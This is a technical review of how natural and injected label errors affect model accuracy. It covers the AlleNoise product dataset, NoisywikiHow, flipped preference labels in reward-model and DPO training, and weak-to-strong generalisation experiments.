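| Training labels | Accuracy at 15% noise | Harm at 15% noise | Accuracy at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (oracle arm) | 74.85 (no noise) | – | – |
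| Symmetric | 71.97 | 2.9 points | 67.29 |
| Next class | 71.92 | 2.9 points | 55.18 |
| Within-branch | 71.77 | 3.1 points | 52.87 |
| Classifier's confusions | 70.75 | 4.1 points | 54.04 |
| Sellers' errors (natural arm) | 63.71 | 11.1 points | – |

Sellers' errors did 8.3 points more harm than symmetric flips, and the most realistic injection rule reproduced only 1.2 points of that difference. A team that relied on that rule would have expected little more than a third of the true harm. Sellers' errors at a rate of 15 per cent did more harm than symmetric flips at 40 per cent.

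Chance cannot explain these differences, since the standard deviation of accuracy between splits was less than 0.2 points in every arm shown at 15 per cent. The translation does not explain them either, because sellers' errors lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on the original Polish titles.

However, none of the four rules copies the sellers' own transition matrix. The last one copies the classifier's confusions, but only roughly. The held-out data contains about 40,000 products, or seven per category on average, so most rows of the matrix are estimated from only a few examples. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the matrix of each natural source directly, which may be why their injected errors predicted the harm much better.

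Rączkowska and colleagues had both labels for every product, so they could have done the same. Errors drawn from the sellers' matrix would show how much of the remaining 7 points comes from some categories having far more errors than others, and how much from which products sellers mislabel within a category.

### Categories with mostly wrong labels

The researchers' explanation is that natural errors are concentrated in certain categories. In the natural arm, 56 per cent of products are in categories with a noise rate below 5 per cent, and 11 per cent are in categories with a rate above 40 per cent. The injection rules mostly give categories a noise rate near 15 per cent.

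Labelling mistakes most affect specialised and popular categories. Sellers often put specialised products in more general categories, listing safety shoes as derby shoes, ankle boots or "other", so the model sees few safety shoes with the right label. Popular categories take in products that belong elsewhere. Many sellers list all-season tyres under summer tyres, for example, so the model learns the summer tyre category less precisely. The rule that draws errors from the classifier's confusions reproduced some of these overfilled categories, but no rule reproduced the specialised ones well.

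The model was much less accurate on categories where more than half of the labels were wrong. This fits the counting argument for random flips, because the correct label in such a category can stop being the most common one. Category size and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.12), so a shortage of examples does not seem to be the cause.

The team also measured how often the model gave mislabelled validation products, which it had not trained on, the same wrong category that the training labels would have given them. This almost never happened with symmetric and next-class noise. It happened for 2 to 8 per cent of the mislabelled products with the two more realistic rules, and for up to 70 per cent with sellers' errors.

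The model had learned which mistakes sellers tend to make, and it made the same kinds of mistakes on new products. Rączkowska and colleagues call this memorisation, but a model cannot memorise the label of a product it has never seen. The model also fitted the sellers' labels in training almost as easily as the correct ones, which suggests that the mistakes follow patterns a model can find in the product titles.

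Part of the contrast with random flips comes from the measure itself. No model can predict a random wrong label on a new product, so the figure for symmetric noise would be near zero no matter how many training labels the model had memorised. A model trained on correct labels would also sometimes choose the seller's wrong category, because the mistakes are plausible.

Even so, the 70 per cent figure helps to explain the size of the harm. Sellers had mislabelled about 15 per cent of the test products. If the model repeats 70 per cent of those mistakes, it gets about 10 per cent of the whole test set wrong in this way, which is close to the 11-point loss. (The match is only approximate, because the oracle arm also got some of these products wrong.)

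### Methods that helped against injected errors

In 2023, Allegro tested seven robust-training methods on 1.3 million listings for construction equipment, with 20 per cent symmetric noise. The noise lowered accuracy from 90.26 to 85.31 per cent, and all seven methods recovered some of the loss. Clipped cross-entropy, the simplest method, did best, bringing accuracy back to 89.51 per cent. It caps the loss of any one example so that a badly wrong label cannot pull the model too far. The researchers concluded that the effect of such noise could be made negligible, but warned that real errors would be different.

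The AlleNoise experiment confirmed the warning. The table shows how much five of its nine methods changed accuracy compared with standard training on the same labels.

| Method | Symmetric | Classifier's confusions | Sellers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Jensen-Shannon loss | +1.31 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Clipped cross-entropy | +1.04 | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Early-learning regularisation | +0.18 | +1.27 | +0.01 |
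| Co-Teaching | +0.45 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| Self-paced learning | +0.59 | −5.17 | −4.61 |

None of the nine methods gained more than 0.02 points on the sellers' errors. Self-paced learning, which drops the examples with the highest loss from each batch, made the results much worse. Rączkowska and colleagues suggest that it discards examples needed for training. The largest category, phone cases, has 18,167 products, but the smallest categories have only five each, so losing even one or two of those products matters.

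This result is weaker because the team tuned the methods for accuracy only on validation products with correct labels. A setting's score did not fall even if the model repeated every seller's mistake, so the tuning favoured settings that interfere little with ordinary training. Co-Teaching, for instance, did not start until about the eighth of ten passes through the data.

Clipped cross-entropy capped each example's loss at 9.5. An example reaches the cap only if the model gives its label a probability below about 1 in 13,000, which is lower than the 1 in 5,692 chance from guessing a category at random. An all-season tyre labelled as a summer tyre would almost certainly not reach the cap, though a toothbrush labelled as a winter tyre might.

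Early-learning regularisation keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions. With the same settings, it gained about 1.3 points under each of the three class-dependent rules but nothing on the sellers' errors, so tuning is a less convincing explanation for its failure there. At 40 per cent noise, it gained between 8 and 11 points under the same three rules.

Outside knowledge seems to help more. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on AlleNoise. Standard training scored 65.75 per cent and Co-Teaching 65.32. Their own method scored 76.28, but it uses GPT-4o to relabel the examples it flags as suspect, so it corrects errors as well as resisting them. Without an oracle arm for the same model, we can't tell how much of the harm remains.

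Robust methods can also help with natural errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-100 images. With about 40 per cent human errors, standard training scored 56.8 per cent, within the range of 53.4 to 59.4 per cent it scored with three kinds of injected error at 40 per cent. Their method added 17 points with human errors and 24 to 25 with injected ones.

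### How Allegro found the errors

The mislabelled products in AlleNoise came from customers' complaints and clean-ups in which Allegro's staff moved products to the right category. The correctly labelled ones are a sample of the most popular products in the same categories. Rączkowska and colleagues reason that these products' labels must be right because Allegro's experts look after products that attract many visitors.

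A category's noise rate depends on how the team collected the data as well as on sellers' mistakes. Suppose the marketplace has 5,000 safety shoes listed correctly and 500 listed in the wrong category, a noise rate of about 9 per cent. If a clean-up finds all 500 and the sample includes only 100 of the correct ones, the noise rate in the dataset is about 83 per cent. Some categories with mostly wrong labels may therefore be ones that staff had recently cleaned up.

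The overall rate has the same problem. Rączkowska and colleagues' introduction describes 15 per cent as the actual level of noise on Allegro, but their appendix explains that they undersampled the catalogue partly to keep the noise near that level. The comparison between arms is still fair because they all have the same rate. But the 11-point loss does not estimate how much harm sellers' errors do at Allegro. It would probably have been smaller with fewer mislabelled products in the training and test data.

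The sampling may also have made the sellers' errors easier to learn. Popular products and products that prompt complaints could differ in ways that show in their titles. A clean-up might move dozens of similar listings by one seller at once. The team removed duplicate titles, but a random split could still put near-copies in both the training and test sets, and the model would then repeat a mistake it had learned from a nearly identical product. Splitting the data by seller would test this.

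### NoisywikiHow and its injected "real-world" noise

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) appear to have found the opposite. They report in *NoisywikiHow* that a language model generalises much better under real-world noise than under symmetric noise at the same rate. Their data consists of 89,143 steps from articles on wikiHow, a how-to website. The model reads one step, such as "Check calories on food packaging", and has to name which of 158 categories its article belongs to, in this case "Losing Weight".

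They also injected what they call real-world noise. For each training step, they found the most similar step from another category by comparing verbs. They then took the steps with the closest matches, replaced each with its match and left the label unchanged. The rule is meant to imitate people's mistakes on hard cases, and it produces instance-dependent noise, but no person made these errors. In this report's terms, both noise arms of the experiment are synthetic.

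Rączkowska and colleagues call the dataset "not directly comparable" to theirs for two reasons. The first, that Wu and colleagues injected their noise, is correct and enough on its own. The second, that human annotators had removed the data's natural errors, misdescribes what the annotators did. Three graduate students judged whether each of 736 category names described an event, and automatic filters did the rest of the cleaning. Nobody checked the individual steps, so wikiHow's own errors probably remain in both the supposedly clean arm and the noisy ones.

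The finding itself is also weaker than it sounds. The table gives the peak accuracy of BART, the model used for the comparison.

| Noise rate | Similar steps swapped in | Symmetric flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.72 | 61.72 |
| 10% | 60.28 | 59.83 |
| 20% | 58.94 | 58.89 |
| 40% | 54.57 | 55.66 |
| 60% | 49.75 | 51.49 |

At peak accuracy, the two kinds of noise did about equal harm up to 20 per cent, and symmetric flips did slightly less at 40 and 60 per cent. Even these differences may be chance, since another model in the study, ALBERT, scored 1.1 points higher with 10 per cent noise than with none. Wu and colleagues base their conclusion on training for 20 passes, after which accuracy had fallen much further with symmetric flips than with swapped steps, just as it had fallen further with flips than with web errors in image classification.

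The swapped steps also resemble those web errors because most or all of the replacements seem to fall outside the 158 categories that the test covers. Wu and colleagues took them from data they had left out of the clean dataset. Learning these replacements should do little harm, whereas a model that learns to label safety shoes as ankle boots will misclassify every safety shoe in the test.

The results for robust methods are consistent across the two datasets. At 40 per cent noise, Co-Teaching added 1.3 points with symmetric flips and nothing with swapped steps. Wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones with symmetric flips, but the losses overlapped with swapped steps, so a method that uses high loss to identify wrong labels could not tell them from correct ones.

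Unlike AlleNoise, NoisywikiHow includes an experiment that moves the errors between categories while holding the noise rate at 10 per cent. Wu and colleagues divided the categories into 68 that are easy to confuse with their neighbours, 36 that need specialist knowledge, and 54 with few examples. Spreading the swapped steps over all three groups lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The table shows the results when they put all the errors in one group. Its noise rates within each group assume that the 10 per cent refers to the whole training set, as the comparison implies.

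| Where the errors fall | Noise rate within the group | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easily confused categories | 18% | 1.6 points |
| Specialist categories | 36% | 2.1 points |
| Categories with few examples | 55% | 3.7 points |

Harm rose as the errors became more concentrated, which supports Rączkowska and colleagues' explanation for AlleNoise. But the groups also differ in other ways. The categories with few examples make up 18 per cent of the training data but 34 per cent of the test set, so errors in those categories affect the test results more. A cleaner experiment would compare the same number of errors within one group, first concentrated in some of its categories and then spread over all of them.

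## Flipped preferences: injecting noise into data that is already noisy

Rączkowska and colleagues could measure the harm done by sellers' mistakes because they knew the correct category of every product. Researchers who train language models on people's preferences seldom know the correct answers. Their datasets record which of two replies somebody chose, and usually nobody has checked the choice. Several teams have still tested how much noise a model tolerates by flipping some of these choices at random. The arm they label 0 per cent is therefore a natural arm with an unknown number of errors, and their synthetic arms add flips to the same data.

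### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

From pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked, a reward model learns to give any reply a score, r. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the language model itself. A reply's score then depends on how much more probable the model makes it than it did before this training.

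### The 2024 result

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They used four public datasets, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, and swapped the better and worse reply in a random share of the training pairs. They reported that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, both on each dataset's own evaluation pairs and on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

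"Unaffected" overstates how well the models held up. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, they kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their peak accuracy on the evaluation pairs, but guessing alone gets half the pairs right. If the peak were 70 per cent, a model that kept 95.4 per cent of it would score 66.8 per cent and lose about a sixth of its lead over guessing. A model that kept 78.9 per cent, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, would score 55.2 per cent and lose about three quarters of that lead.

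Shen and colleagues attribute the models' tolerance of flipped labels to falling confidence. If people prefer a reply with probability q, random flips at rate p change the recorded probability to q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, a 90 per cent preference is recorded as 66 per cent. As with any symmetric noise between two classes, the favoured reply stays the same while p is below one half, and accuracy depends only on which reply is favoured. The models' predicted probabilities did move towards 0.5 as the team flipped more labels. Calibration improved on one dataset, UltraFeedback, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

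Lower confidence could still matter when the reward model is used for reinforcement learning. A 90 per cent preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, and a 66 per cent preference to only 0.66. Reinforcement learning usually weighs the score against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so smaller differences would act like a heavier penalty. Lower confidence would not affect a developer who only uses the reward model to pick the best of several replies, because the order is the same.

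### Flipping labels that are already wrong

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at the start and the experimenter flips a random share p. The labels that end up wrong are the wrong ones left alone, e(1 − p), and the right ones flipped, (1 − e)p. The true noise rate is therefore

e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = e + p − 2ep.

If 2,500 of 10,000 preference pairs are already labelled wrongly and the experimenter flips 3,000 pairs at random, about 750 flips correct an error and 2,250 create one. That leaves about 4,000 wrong labels, so the noise rate rises from 25 to 40 per cent, rather than from 0 to 30 as it would if the original labels were all correct.

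| Wrong at the start | After 10% flips | After 30% flips | After 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% | 42% |
| 25% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| 40% | 42% | 46% | 48% |

A starting rate of 25 per cent is within the usual range, which Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put at 20 to 40 per cent in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*.

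The correct label's lead over the wrong one is 1 minus twice the total noise rate. With an original error rate of e and a share p of labels flipped deliberately, the lead is (1 − 2e)(1 − 2p). By the rule of thumb for random flips, the number of labels a model needs is proportional to one over the square of the lead. Flipping 30 per cent of the labels therefore multiplies that number by 6.25, whatever the value of e. If the original errors were also random, an original error rate of 25 per cent had already multiplied it by 4. Comparing the arms cannot show this earlier increase, because every arm contains the original errors.

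Errors with a pattern are worse. Suppose the 25 per cent comes from five twelfths of the pairs, on which annotators choose the wrong reply 60 per cent of the time (perhaps because it is longer). After 30 per cent random flips, 54 per cent of the labels on those pairs are wrong. Given plenty of data, the model gets these pairs wrong with or without the added flips. The experimenter would measure no harm from the flips and might call the dataset robust, although its natural errors had made two fifths of the predictions wrong.

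Noisy test labels also hide harm. If a quarter of them are wrong, and those errors are independent of the model's, a real 10-point drop in accuracy shows up as a 5-point drop.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, state that data with a manual flip rate of 0 per cent can still contain noise. They avoided the problem with test labels by having GPT-5 compare the trained model's replies with those it gave before preference training. They tested reward models by using them to pick the best of 20 replies. The table gives the win rates (the share of comparisons that the new replies won) on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

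| Dataset | Language model | Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| | | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| | Qwen-3-1.7B | Reward model | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| | | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| TL;DR | Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| | | DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| | Qwen-3-1.7B | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
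| | | DPO | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

In every row, raising the flip rate from 20 to 40 per cent did more harm than raising it from 0 to 20 per cent, although each step would add the same 10 points of true noise if e is 25 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also propose a corrected loss, which raised DPO's win rate by 5 to 14 points even with no added flips. They take this as a sign that the loss counters noise already in the data. But the gain is a poor measure of that noise, because IPO, an older variant of DPO with no correction for noise, scored 86.5 for Llama on TL;DR, while the corrected loss scored 86.3.

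*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on safety preferences with 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the labels flipped. Plain DPO's win rates were 44.2, 45.1, 43.2 and 41.8 per cent. The rise at 10 per cent is more likely due to chance than to repaired errors, because random flips break more labels than they repair when fewer than half are wrong. If 25 per cent are wrong to begin with, flips break three labels for each one they repair. The win rate also reflected little of the damage, since the share of replies that one safety classifier judged unsafe rose from 57.1 to 69.1 per cent.

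### A reward model as the oracle

One solution is to replace human labellers with an oracle. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model to label pairs of replies, then trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimised replies against the proxy and measured how the gold score changed, which would have been too expensive to do with people. In such a set-up, the correct label is whichever reply the gold model scores higher, so the experimenter knows the noise rate exactly.

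Gao, Alon and Metzler used this design to study noise. For summaries and for dialogue, they trained a gold model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight replies to each prompt, and they grouped the replies into four pairs for the gold model to judge. They then corrupted the gold model's choices at rates from 5 to 50 per cent, trained the small model on them with DPO, and had the gold model compare the trained model's replies with the original model's. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

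Below 30 per cent noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40 per cent the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 per cent noise, where the win rate stayed above one half, but did slight damage at 50 per cent. This pattern may also explain the 2024 threshold. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at the start, flipping 30 to 40 per cent of all labels produces true noise of 40 to 45 per cent, which is about where the win rate begins to fall steeply.

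Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three ways of adding errors to preference data. The first flipped choices at random. The second was more likely to flip a pair the closer its two gold scores were. The third added random noise to each reply's score before comparing the replies, to imitate an imperfect reward model. At equal noise rates, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that only the rate of noise matters, not its type.

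That conclusion is too strong for natural errors. Under all three rules, the better reply in any pair is still more likely to win than to lose, so none of them can create a kind of pair on which most labels are wrong, which was the harmful case in the arithmetic above. By contrast, a real reward model that overrates long replies makes the same mistake on every long reply.

The gold model's judgements are also only assumed to be correct. The experiment shows what happens when labels depart from those judgements, but not how often the judgements themselves are wrong.

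### Relabelling 20 to 25 per cent of the pairs

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) worked directly on the natural errors. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then flipped every label that did not match the trained model's prediction. This changed 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version of the data and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's replies with those of the model before DPO.

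| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Labels flipped where the reward model disagreed | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The team concluded that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled, and used the flipped labels as ground truth for the rest of the study.

The TL;DR gain is too small to support this. With 4,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the win rates are independent, not counting variation between training runs. The HH-RLHF gain of 4.7 points is probably real, but we can't tell from it how many flips were right. If a share x of them were, the noise rate fell by 25 × (2x − 1) points, which is 5 points if 60 per cent of the flips were right and 20 points if 90 per cent were.

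The gain might not come from corrected errors. After the flips, every label agrees with a single scoring function, and consistent labels may be easier to learn from even when some are wrong. Another possible explanation is that the judge, Claude, was instructed to give the ranking that most people would give. A reward model trained on everyone's choices also learns what most people prefer, so its flips would raise the score even if the flipped labels were sincere minority opinions.

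Another result from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues shows that the labels being flipped are not a true oracle. They trained a different reward model on GPT-4o's labels plus human labels for 6 or 7 per cent of the pairs. Its labels differed from the "ground truth" on 10 to 12 per cent of test pairs, yet DPO on them gave win rates of 58.1 on HH-RLHF and 62.3 on TL;DR, higher than DPO on the ground truth. If the ground truth were a true oracle, labels that depart from it should not normally train a better model.

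Two additions would make the experiment more informative. Experts could judge a few hundred of the flipped pairs without seeing either label, to estimate x. An arm that deleted the disputed pairs instead of flipping them would show whether the new labels helped or whether removing the old ones was enough.

### Flips that depend on the pair

People presumably make more mistakes when two replies are similar in quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias simulated this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of replies, and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. In one condition, the reply with the higher gold score always won. In the other, the winner was drawn at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. With the formula's noise setting at 1, a pair whose scores differ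 by 0.2 is mislabelled 45 per cent of the time, while a pair whose scores differ by 3 is mislabelled less than 5 per cent of the time.

In both conditions, the improvement in gold score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Noise can lower the scores without changing the form of this law, but the loss may be modest because the improvement depends on M only through its logarithm. If randomly flipping 30 per cent of the labels is equivalent to having 6.25 times fewer labels, 300,000 noisy comparisons are equivalent to 48,000 clean ones, which lowers √log M by less than 8 per cent.

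Flips on close pairs also do little harm because the two replies are almost equally good. They even carry information, because a reward model can learn that the difference is small from labels in which the better reply wins 55 per cent of the time. If it always won, the model would learn only which reply is better. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that labels vary in this way.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, also flipped close comparisons more often, and found that performance held steady or rose slightly as the noise increased. With one of their two methods, accuracy rose from 80.6 to 84.3 per cent. However, they flipped only the labels for which of two preferences was stronger, not the labels for which reply was better, so the experiment does not show that models tolerate errors in ordinary preferences.

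Flips can do far more damage when they follow a pattern the model can learn. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) calculated a flip probability for each pair from the length of the replies, how predictable the text was, and the difference in reward. They flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. The rule's weights started at random, so it was not necessarily more likely to flip close pairs. The table shows how a 1-billion-parameter model performed after DPO on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the better reply is usually obvious.

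| Labels flipped | Accuracy on clean test pairs | Accuracy if the model had learned the rule perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 90 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 80 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 70 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 60 |

Accuracy fell by almost one percentage point for each percentage point of noise, as it would if the model were reproducing the flips on new pairs. Flipping ten per cent of the preferences in this way also cut the win rate from 87.0 to 34.1. There was no arm with random flips for comparison, but random flips at these rates would have left the better reply as the more likely label for every pair.

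The same study's results on UltraFeedback are harder to use. Before flipping any preferences, the team removed pairs with nearly equal scores, which reduced the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. The arm without flips kept the full set, so it differs from the others in size and difficulty as well as noise, and is not a matched control.

### Errors and disagreements

All these experiments assume that one reply in each pair is better. Shen and colleagues cite 73 per cent agreement between annotators who judged replies to general instructions. If each pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability e, two annotators agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73 per cent then means each annotator is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. But agreement would also be 73 per cent if nobody made a mistake and about 16 per cent of people preferred the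 other reply.

What counts as harm depends on whether the minority labels are mistakes or opinions. Gao, Alon and Metzler define noise as any departure from a ground truth such as an expert's preference. Wang and colleagues assume that, without noise, the better reply would always be preferred, so their correction, set for 16 per cent noise, would train a model towards complete confidence in the majority's choice. That is right if the other 16 per cent of labels were mistakes, but if they were opinions, the correct target was 84 per cent confidence, which the uncorrected labels already gave.

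Xu, Ye and colleagues separate uncertain preferences from flipped labels in principle. In their model, a person first forms a preference, which may be uncertain, and an outside influence such as distraction then sometimes flips the label. But the labels alone are not always enough to distinguish these stages. If 90 per cent of people prefer a reply and 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the reply gets 74 per cent of the votes. It would get the same share if 74 per cent of people preferred it and no labels were flipped.

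Some preference labels are errors, such as when an annotator prefers a false answer because it sounds confident. In mathematics, a program can often catch these. For matters of taste, the ground truth would have to be the share of people who prefer each reply, and measuring that takes many votes per pair. Asking the same annotators again some weeks later would help distinguish errors from matters of taste, because people should repeat their opinions more often than their slips.

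## Weak models as teachers: errors a student can imitate

In some of the preference experiments, a large "gold" model served as the oracle and a smaller model learned from its labels. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a small, less accurate model labels the data and a larger one learns from it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In its experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, the large models nearly always became more accurate than the small ones that had taught them. The size of the improvement depended partly on whether the student could learn to predict its teacher's mistakes.

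### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label a new set of examples. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on these weak labels and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. The second version, which they call the strong ceiling, is the oracle arm. The student trained on weak labels is a natural arm, because the small model really makes these errors. Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student on a scale between its teacher and the ceiling:

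PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's errors did no harm.

One experiment used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, as the teacher. The students were simple classifiers that used features from two stronger networks, which had learned from unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

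| Student's network | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% | 3.0 points |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% | 10.7 points |

The ResNet-50 student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 58 per cent. The ViT student was more accurate but had a lower PGR, and it lost over three times as many points to the teacher's errors. PGR is therefore a poor guide to harm unless the size of the gap is also known.

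On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50 per cent. In chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. It was only about 10 per cent when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred. (The "correct" labels for that task were people's choices, so its ceiling was not a true oracle arm.)

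Students did much better on the language tasks when trained with a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

### Imitable and random errors at equal accuracy

To test how the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues built a case in which the student could reproduce its teacher exactly. The task was to classify proposed answers to science questions from the SciQ dataset as correct or incorrect. A mid-sized language model turned each question into a long list of numbers, called features, and a linear classifier learned to predict from them whether the answer was correct. The weak teachers received only the first k features, while the student received all of them and could learn any rule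 a teacher could by ignoring the extra ones. The teachers trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000.

For the synthetic arm, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the teacher's. They also tried a mixture, adding random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features.

| Labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Teacher's own labels | Little better than the teacher |
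| Correct labels with random flips, equally accurate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| 300-feature teacher's labels with random flips | About as accurate as the 300-feature teacher |

When trained on the teacher's own labels, the student agreed with the teacher on test questions more often than the teacher was right, so it must have learned some of the teacher's mistakes.

The counting argument for random flips explains the difference. After random flips, the correct answer is still the most common label on every topic. But a teacher that lacks the features for a topic can mislabel most of it, and the student learns to make the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels would copy the teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero. In the mixture, the flips average out and leave the 300-feature teacher's answers,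 including its mistakes.

In the linear experiment, the student can always imitate its teacher, but a real student model may not be able to. The team therefore also fine-tuned whole language models on sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. One set contained the teacher's real mistakes. In the others, the team flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions that the ceiling model was least confident about or answered correctly with the most confidence.

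PGR varied widely between these patterns. With the teacher's real mistakes, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them much faster. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. Injected errors can therefore be easy to imitate too, as were the preference flips that followed a pattern.

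In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's verdict. The student then only had to read the verdict and repeat it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. (A teacher can also pass on errors through its scores for individual tokens, as later experiments on distillation show.)

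### Whether larger students copy fewer mistakes

Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models.

A simpler explanation is that larger students may just know more to begin with. The language tasks have only two possible answers, so a student agrees with a teacher's mistake whenever it gets the same question wrong. The finding that larger students agree less with their teachers' mistakes therefore means that they are more accurate on those questions. Comparing the student's errors with the ceiling model's errors on the same questions would show how many of the student's came from the teacher.

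Better evidence of copying comes from accuracy during training. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its teacher, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak, which requires correct labels to find, added about 5 percentage points to PGR on this task and 15 on the language tasks. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) derive a similar pattern for small image networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. With plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but the researchers observed that training for too long can then make the student worse.

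Burns and colleagues caution that small models may make different kinds of errors than people do. Human errors may also be easier to copy, because language models learn from human text and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. If so, the paper's results are too optimistic about human supervision. They propose checking this by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. Pretraining may also have included similar questions, which would make the right answers easier to elicit. The AlexNet experiment avoids this second problem because its students' networks were pretrained without image labels.

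### Weak labels for features, correct labels for answers

Training on wrong labels can make a model's answers worse but still improve its internal features. On a subset of the language tasks Burns and colleagues tested, a linear classifier trained on correct labels scored 72 per cent using the original model's features and 78 per cent using its features after fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent.

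Robinson, Jegelka and Sra had already studied this kind of two-stage training in *Strength from Weakness* (2020). A network learns features from many weak labels, and a second model uses these features to learn from a few correct labels. They compared two sources of weak labels for CIFAR-10. The first was another network, trained on separate images to 90 per cent accuracy. For the second, they kept each correct label with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise redrew it from all ten classes, which left about 91 per cent of the labels correct.

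The researchers measured how fast the error falls as the number of correct labels, n, grows. If the error is proportional to 1/n^γ, a larger γ means faster learning. They increased the number of weak labels in proportion to n².

| Weak labels | γ without weak labels | γ with weak labels | Fall in error from ten times as many correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 90%-accurate network | 0.46 | 0.97 | 9.3-fold |
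| Random errors | 0.45 | 0.81 | 6.5-fold |

The network's errors harmed the learning rate less than random errors did, the reverse of the SciQ result. The two baselines, which used no weak labels, agreed closely, which suggests that the difference is more than chance.

The second stage probably explains the reversal, because errors that a student can imitate are most harmful when nothing corrects them afterwards. In the theory of Robinson and colleagues, the benefit of weak labels depends on how well a network can learn to predict them, and no network can predict random flips on new images. If the labelling network often calls cats dogs, a student that learns this error may still have features that separate the two animals, and the correct labels in the second stage can then correct the names.

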